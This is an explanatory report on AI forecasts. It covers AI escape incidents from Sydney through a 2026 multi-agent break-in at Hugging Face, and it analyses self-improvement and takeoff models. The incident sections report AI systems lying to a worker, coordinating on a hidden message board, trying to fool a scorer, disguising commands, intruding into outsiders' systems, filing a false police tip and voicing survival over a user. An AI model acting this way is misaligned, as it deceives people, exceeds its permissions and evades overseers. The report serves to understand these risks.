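| Chau: AI progress is slowing | 2023 onwards | Failed, too slow |
| Sanders: transformative AGI less than 1% likely | 2043 | Open |
| Hanson: "Centuries" to AGI | No date | Open |
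| Pause letter: risk of losing control | No date | Undecidable |
| Yudkowsky: superhuman AI most likely kills everyone | No date | Undecidable unless someone builds it |

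## Did AI systems escape human control, as some warned?

Some AI systems have escaped human control, but only in the narrow sense of getting out of their test environments. In the worst known case, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, before people regained control. The break-in happened more than three years after the first widely publicised scares.

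### The scares of early 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a new chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, and in long conversations it sometimes took on a persona called Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the system. Sydney told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When Roose asked about a hidden "shadow self", the chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free and alive, and said such a self might do things like hacking and spreading misinformation. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

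Sydney could not act on any of this. It could search the web and write replies, but it could not run programs or contact anyone, and it kept no memory between conversations. Microsoft capped conversations at five questions, and the persona mostly disappeared. The episode was good evidence that a large company could release a chatbot without knowing how it would behave, but weak evidence that the AI had plans of its own, because a model that has learned to continue text will often answer a question about its dark side in the style of the many stories about rebellious machines.

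The next scare came from a safety test of GPT-4. Before releasing the model in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, check whether early versions could replicate themselves. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether it could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself more robust if it started with a little money and a cloud-computing account. They concluded that it was ineffective at this.

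Most people heard only about one part of the test, which involved TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle. Retellings often left out that the researchers had suggested TaskRabbit and that a person operated the website for the model. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, so the test did show that a model might deceive someone to finish a task, but it also showed that the model could not get far without help.

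At the end of March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that seemed to supply what GPT-4 lacked. It ran GPT-4 in a loop. The model split a goal into tasks, carried one out by searching the web or writing a file, checked the result and chose the next task. But it often lost track of the goal or repeated the same step until the user gave up.

In April an anonymous user set up a version named ChaosGPT and gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons, saved a note about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and asked another AI agent for help, but that agent declined. It also posted about its plans on Twitter. ChaosGPT failed because GPT-4 could not turn the hostile goals its user had chosen into a working plan.

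Some people still thought AI could kill everyone very soon. *2023 in AI predictions* includes a post from that November by someone named Tammy, who complained that people heard "between 0 and 5 years" as five years, and added, "we could actually all die of AI next month." This did not happen the following month, but that is only weak evidence against Tammy's view. Even if catastrophe were certain within five years and equally likely in every month, the chance of it happening in any single month would be less than 2%. The three years that have now passed are stronger evidence, because there would have been about a 60% chance of catastrophe in that time. The five-year range ends in November 2028.

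### Why no serious escape came before 2026

Nobody has reported an AI system escaping human control with serious consequences between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from June 2025, described models that resorted to blackmail in simulated companies, but reported no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. Later that year, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic was judging its own products, but no outside event contradicted its assessment.

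Some AI systems broke out in small ways. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had used a misconfigured part of the test system to get the answer to a hacking exercise after the exercise's target failed to start. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that around December 2025 an agent belonging to the security firm Xbow broke into a system and stole login credentials because staff had forgotten to switch on its guardrails for a lab test.

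Nothing worse happened mainly because the models of those years could not sustain long chains of action. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will complete 10 steps about 82% of the time, 100 steps about 13% of the time, and 500 steps almost never. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the July 2026 intrusion took roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Many of those actions must have failed, but by then agents could notice a failure and try something else, and they could complete far longer tasks.

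People may also have missed some escapes. Anthropic learned only in August 2026 that one of its models had gained access to a stranger's system in January. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Similar minor cases from 2024 or 2025 could still come to light, but an escape that did serious damage would have been much harder to overlook.

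### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and submit a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without access to the internet.

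OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that both restrictions had already failed in training. On 12 May an agent left a note for others on an internal service for installing software, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. Agents came to use the service as an unofficial message board. In early July their traffic knocked it offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The managers in charge did not know about the message board, and by 8 July the agents had a new one. The agents broke into Hugging Face that weekend.

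The forecaster Ajeya Cotra was one of three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI. They came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had imagined a few agents breaking out separately. The investigators instead found about 1,200 agents in contact with each other, 700 of which worked together on the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

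The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) said in its July announcement that the models had gone after the solutions, but the agents had already worked out how to obtain the flag for any task. They had read about ExploitGym online and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. According to Cotra, most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it. About 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied contained commands that the agent had disguised as different ones. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how the agents had found the flag, so they had no need to fool it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance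 footage.

This account of the motive is probably right, but it rests on an investigation that relied heavily on AI agents, because there was far too much material for three people to read. One of those agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators do not think it deceived them, but they cannot confirm that.

OpenAI attributes the agents' persistence to test tasks they could not do and to training that had rewarded bad habits. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. During an earlier training run, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts, and some had earned high rewards by doing so.

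Some agents read the message board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left. One paused because it had no permission to attack a real company. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent took the message as authorisation and went ahead.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, and used four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

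Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company linked its models to the intrusion the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, a team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and on 27 June staff looked into an alert and let the test continue. Booth reported that no law obliged OpenAI to disclose any of this. The relevant statutes in California and New York apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

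Experts disagreed about how significant the incident was. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what people should expect of much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute placed more of the blame on the test environment, which she said was never truly sealed because it was connected to a service for downloading software. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Snehal Antani, who runs the security firm Horizon3.ai, accused the leading labs of "fear-mongering" and recalled that a Horizon3.ai prototype had left its co-founder's home network in 2019 and begun scanning other systems.

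Antani's example shows that a breakout alone is weak evidence of advanced AI, since a program can leave its environment just because a firewall is badly configured. But the 2019 prototype did not recruit hundreds of other agents, find unknown flaws in two companies' systems or disguise what it was doing.

### Anthropic's incidents

Other companies then looked for incidents of their own. By September Anthropic had found four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions told them that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the test and left them with internet access. This partly excuses the models' behaviour, but Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. However, each case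 involved a single agent that stuck to its exercise, and none tried to hide what it had done.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required payment or an access token, and bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

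The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one was about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic told the police about it more than two months later, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

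Anthropic had given the model access to the web, so the false tip was not an escape but a failure to stay within the spirit of a task. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic called most of the October cases examples of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. OpenAI also named persistence as one cause of the Hugging Face attack, so models from both companies seem to share the fault. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training.

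How common such behaviour is depends heavily on the setting, and ordinary use looks much safer than a hard hacking task with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed signs of internet access. The search found no case as severe as the four already known, although Claude itself did the reviewing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

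### Predicted and actual loss of control

Anyone who expected a dangerous escape within months of GPT-4 was wrong by at least two years. Forecasts with later dates did better. Jacob Steinhardt's forecast about mathematics already looks too cautious. He also expected language models to have superhuman hacking abilities by 2030, and the agents that broke into two companies in July 2026 suggest that this date was not too early.

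The models attacked real systems while trying to complete a test, "rather than going completely rogue", as Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) put it. Their motive was nothing like Sydney's supposed longing for freedom or the hatred of humanity that a user wrote into ChaosGPT. But the more careful warnings never depended on malice. They were based on the argument that an AI with almost any goal has reason to acquire access and resources and to avoid interference, because these would help it achieve that goal. OpenAI's account fits this argument well, since some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

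The incident seriously compromised one outside company for a few days, and nobody was hurt. This was far less severe than the extinction that Yudkowsky and others had warned of without giving a date.

Recovery was possible because the agents still depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI stopped the test, restricted access to the research model and paused some of its training. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had copied itself elsewhere, an ability ARC had looked for in GPT-4. If it had, stopping the test would not have been enough. The break-in would also have been fairly easy to prevent. OpenAI found that its existing monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day beforehand. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure also fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that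 ChatGPT uses.

One can therefore read the record as showing that the warnings were right about the kind of failure but early. Models did deceive, coordinate and break out in pursuit of a goal nobody had given them, and their makers did not notice for weeks. One can also read it as a series of limited security failures that differ from a takeover in the most important respect, because people could still put things right. The first reading supports people who predicted that companies would lose control of their systems. It gives much less support to those who predicted that the first serious loss of control would be permanent, since there was time to investigate and change course.

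Cotra thinks the gap between the two is closing. She wrote in late August that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover, by which she meant how far the behaviour had gone, not the probability of a takeover. She worries that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring later and stronger models into it, and gain control of the company as it handed over more of its work. She expects leading models to be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027. This forecast will be hard to grade, because a company that finds no hidden operation will not know whether its models were unable to set one up or hid it well.

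## Why did AI not improve itself into superintelligence by 2025?

AI did not improve itself into superintelligence by 2025 mainly because it could not do AI research without people. The models of 2023 to 2025 could do parts of the work, and people did the rest at roughly their old speed. Limited computing power and slow experiments also held progress back, but they would have mattered more if AI could have done all of the research by itself.

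### The five steps of the loop

To improve an AI system, somebody has to choose an idea, code it, run an experiment, judge the result, and train the next model using whatever worked. AI has to do all five steps to keep improving itself without people.

In 2023 AI helped mainly with the code, and not with much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff between 2023 and 2025 asking chatbots for short snippets and copying the output into a text editor. Agents that could write and edit entire files came in 2025. As late as January of that year, AI wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

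AI was also starting to do some of the other steps. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite evidence that AI could beat human experts at some AI research tasks when both had two hours, though people did better with more time. In some situations, language models were better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. One automated system thought of ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

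Roughly, the best models of each year could do this much:

| Step | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an idea | Make suggestions | Make suggestions | Sometimes pick winners better than experts |
| Write the code | Short snippets | Longer snippets | Whole files, with people checking |
| Run the experiment | Hardly at all | Small ones lasting an hour or two | Small ones from start to finish |
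| Judge the result | Hardly at all | If a program could score it | If a program could score it, and occasionally otherwise |
| Train the next model | No | No | No, apart from writing some of the code |

It also matters how long a piece of work AI could finish.

### How long a task AI could finish

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed METR's measure of this. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a skilled person anything from one second to 30 hours. A three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted this curve to each model's results:

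*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. The model's time horizon is *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, because the bracket is zero when *t* equals *h*.

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks:

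| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |

These figures are approximate. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under 3 hours to over 12, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements.

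The trend is clearer than any single figure. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, when GPT-2 could manage two-second tasks. METR's later estimates put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Part of this speed-up may come from the choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this analysis, the rise from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less impressive than it looks, and the later rise to Opus 4.5 was a bigger achievement.

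The kinds of mistakes changed too. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. In 12 of its attempts, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, which is how Auto-GPT used to get stuck. Only 2 of o1's attempts failed this way. But o1 gave up too soon in 16, twice as many as GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder.

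A horizon of five hours sounds like most of a working day, but it is less useful for research than that suggests:

- **Reliability.** The horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter. Kwa and colleagues' original figure for o3 was 110 minutes, which implies roughly 18 to 28 minutes at 80%.
- **Context.** METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the AI to a new hire or a freelancer, because the people it timed did not know the projects. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, Opus 4.5's horizon would be between about 20 minutes and an hour of an experienced insider's time.
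- **Messiness.** The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Models did worse when nobody had spelled out what success meant or when they had to go looking for information, which is normal in research.
- **Gaps.** On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A research loop that includes even one task of the second kind needs a person.

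Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the AI Futures Project guessed serious self-improvement would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months. At the end of 2025, the best model on METR's list was about five doublings short of one working month (about 167 hours).

### Why partial automation gave only a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI becomes able to do three weeks' worth of the work instantly. People still need seven weeks for the rest, so the project goes only 10/7, or 1.43, times as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work in no time, then

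speed-up = 1/(1 − *f*)

If AI did a fraction *f* = 30% of the work instantly, the speed-up would be 1/0.7 = 1.43. Real AI takes time, and its work needs checking. If it does its 30% three times as fast as people would, the speed-up falls to 1/(0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25.

The formula gives a small speedup until most of the work is automated, and then a very large one. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed. Going from 90% to 95% also doubles it, and at 99% the work goes a hundred times as fast. When AI does only a small part of research, we should expect little acceleration, whether or not a takeoff is a few years away.

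Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of its research in February 2026, which implies a speed-up by a factor of at most 1.01. The true speed-up was probably greater, because this calculation leaves out all the help Claude gave on work led by people, but AI had evidently taken over very little of the research.

Eth and Davidson point out that people can move to the tasks AI cannot do. If AI did 95% of the tasks, human researchers could all work on the other 5% and give it 20 times the effort it gets today. But extra people do not speed up every task, such as a three-month training run, which would not finish in four and a half days if there were 20 times as many researchers.

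### Did AI make programmers faster?

In early 2025, AI appears to have slowed down at least one group of programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial for METR between February and June, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks that needed doing on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

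The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the jobs took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

Earlier experiments had found that AI saved developers a lot of time, but often on artificial exercises. In one, developers built a very simple web server, which models had probably seen many times in training. METR's developers worked on projects that they already knew very well, which averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, so AI had less to add. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They also warned that the result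 did not show that AI is useless in other settings.

The trial shows more about people's judgement than about AI. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a sounder lesson than "AI slows down developers". AI researchers do different work from the developers in the trial, so it cannot show how much AI helped inside the leading companies. But it does mean that researchers' impressions of being faster are poor evidence that a self-improvement loop had begun.

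METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. A bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR concluded that its data were unreliable and that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates.

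In a May survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. The developers in that trial had also thought AI was helping them in spring 2025. Even if 1.3 is right, that improvement is useful but far too small to start a takeoff.

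### When does each improvement speed up the next?

If AI did all the research, whether progress accelerated would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work one gets from a fixed amount of hardware. Let *C* be all the research effort that has ever gone into improving that software. A simple model links them like this:

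*S* = *C*^*r*

The number *r* is the returns to research. Each time the total research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times.

When *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *C* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. For *S* to double once, *C* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling multiplies *C* by the same factor, but starts from a total that is already 2^(1/*r*) times as large, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research. Twice as many researchers are now doing it. Each doubling therefore takes

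2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, this equals 1 and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is lower, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if *r* is higher, each takes less time. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
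| Second | 8.1 | 6 | 4.9 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6 | 2.7 |
| All five | 59 | 30 | 21 |

At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. At *r* = 1.4, each takes about 18% less time, so the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds about 5.6 times the first (1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + …). Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three years. This cannot happen, because there is a limit to what any software can do on a fixed set of chips, and *r* must fall as AI approaches it. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

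Progress can also be very fast for a while when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in one month. Software would become about 30 times as efficient in just under a year before progress slowed substantially. For this reason, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats the initial speed-up from full automation separately from *r*.

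This model did not apply in 2023 to 2025, because in it research effort grows in proportion to *S*, which is only true if AI does the research. People were still doing nearly all of it, so effort grew about as fast as companies could hire. Without automated researchers, there would have been no explosion even if *r* had been 4. The missed dates are therefore almost no evidence about whether *r* is above or below 1.

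### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any research, by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of people working on them has grown. Eth and Davidson collected these central estimates, the first five of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error (use of data) | 1.6 |
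| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last estimate is very rough. It divides the typical yearly improvement in algorithms (28%) by the yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates (7%). Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI is between 1 and 4, because most of the estimates leave out improvements made to models after their main training. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation might affect the economy, uses about 1.25 for software, a figure also taken from Epoch's research.

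Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill say the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realize.

Chan and colleagues calculate what these central estimates imply. They use a more general model, in which doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress. They start from software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months. If AI then did all the research and nothing else limited progress, each doubling would take about 24% less time than the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

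These estimates are not very reliable. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which does not account for how good the researchers were. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. If so, the true *r* on a fixed set of chips is lower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) seems right to conclude that the returns may be high enough for explosive growth but that the evidence is inconclusive.

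### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is the supply of computing power. Automated researchers need chips both to think of ideas and to test them, so a million sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two models of AI research. In the first, labour could largely replace computing power, so the loop could plausibly speed up on a fixed set of chips. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, labour could barely replace computing power, so adding researchers alone would not be enough to speed up the loop. In support of small experiments, Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI accurately predicted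 some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But predicting how a known method will scale up is easier than finding out whether a new one works.

Software progress may accelerate greatly even if computing power is a bottleneck. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard economic formula in which labour and computing power are only weak substitutes. Under one plausible setting of the formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. At that speed, a year's progress would take about 12 days.

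Training time is another constraint. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. About 33 months passed between the release of GPT-4 and the end of 2025, enough for eleven three-month runs in a row with no time between them. Companies can improve a model without retraining it from the start, so this isn't a strict limit on how often AI could get better. But long training runs make a takeoff lasting days or weeks hard to imagine with the methods of those years.

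Chan and colleagues also expect text on the internet to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from those that succeed. This works less well in biology, where checking an answer may take several weeks in a laboratory.

### Would progress be sudden or gradual?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, had argued for years about whether a takeoff would come suddenly. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that one AI would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. He later expected some new insight to upset forecasts based on steady trends, much as people could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920. Christiano thought that so many people would be trying to build valuable AI that, by the time any system appeared,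 a slightly worse version would already be in wide use. In 2018 he defined a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubled over four years before it first doubled in one. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean growth of about 19% a year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpreted human evolution differently. Yudkowsky saw a warning in it, since human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains but only humans went to the moon. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for engineering ability, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

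Events from 2023 to 2025 mostly matched Christiano's expectations. AI improved quickly but along fairly predictable trends, several companies remained close competitors, and businesses spent heavily on AI long before it could replace a researcher. In 2026, Alexander found no shift like the one Yudkowsky had expected. The closest thing was the faster growth in time horizons from 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Alexander also judged that recursive self-improvement had "barely begun to have effects".

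Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on one bet. In November 2021 Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both forecasters were too cautious, with Brier scores of 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 or better for Yudkowsky (lower is better). The result shows that progress in mathematics was faster than either expected, but not that it was sudden.

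Some people expected even less than Christiano. *State of play of AI progress*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argued that AI was getting better at many tasks at once and would not become intelligent enough to cause "seismic shifts in the nature of certain domains". That prediction already looks wrong for mathematics after the Navier–Stokes proof.

But neither side's main prediction has been tested, because Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about what would happen once AI could do the work of its own designers. Steady trends before that point may not continue after it. In the bottleneck formula, a smooth rise in AI's share of research from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times.

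### Weighing the explanations

AI most likely did not take off by 2025 because it lacked the abilities it needed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls Daniel Kokotajlo's view in early 2024 that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and mainly needed training in those. This described the problem well, though the other gaps in METR's results suggest that long tasks were not the only weakness.

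A shortage of chips to run AI researchers was probably not the main obstacle. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research, so OpenAI could match the daily work of 20 million researchers. The estimate describes 2026 and could be off by a factor of ten either way, but even a hundredth of that number would be many times the research staff of any AI company. OpenAI could have run many AI researchers by the end of 2025, but it had none good enough to be worth running.

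Computing power did matter indirectly. Companies needed more of it to train the stronger models of 2024 and 2025, and growth in effective compute was one of the main reasons those models could do things that GPT-4 could not. With far more chips in 2023, the missing abilities would probably have come sooner. Slow experiments also delayed them by limiting how quickly human researchers could find better methods. But neither limit was stopping an automated loop, because no such loop existed yet.

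The timing of reasoning models probably made the largest difference. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, a year and a half after GPT-4. On METR's figures, the time horizon barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then grew about 60-fold in the next year and a half. GPT-4o may not have been the best model of its time at METR's tasks, which would exaggerate the contrast. If horizons had doubled every 89 days from GPT-4's release, they would have reached about 130 hours by the time of Opus 4.5, instead of 5. That is close to a working month and within the range that the AI Futures Project thought might be enough.

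Reasoning models probably could not have come that early, because their training rewards a model's successful attempts, and a weak model has too few successes to learn from. But the calculation suggests that forecasters who expected a takeoff by 2025 were not necessarily wrong by decades. As AI becomes able to do all five steps, the speed of any takeoff will depend much more on computing power and training time.

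## Is AI speeding up its own development in 2026?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks investigating the company and estimated that its models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. People still direct the research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication, but it still led Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues to bring their forecasts forward to 2027, the year of the takeoff in their scenario *AI 2027*.

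### What METR found

METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

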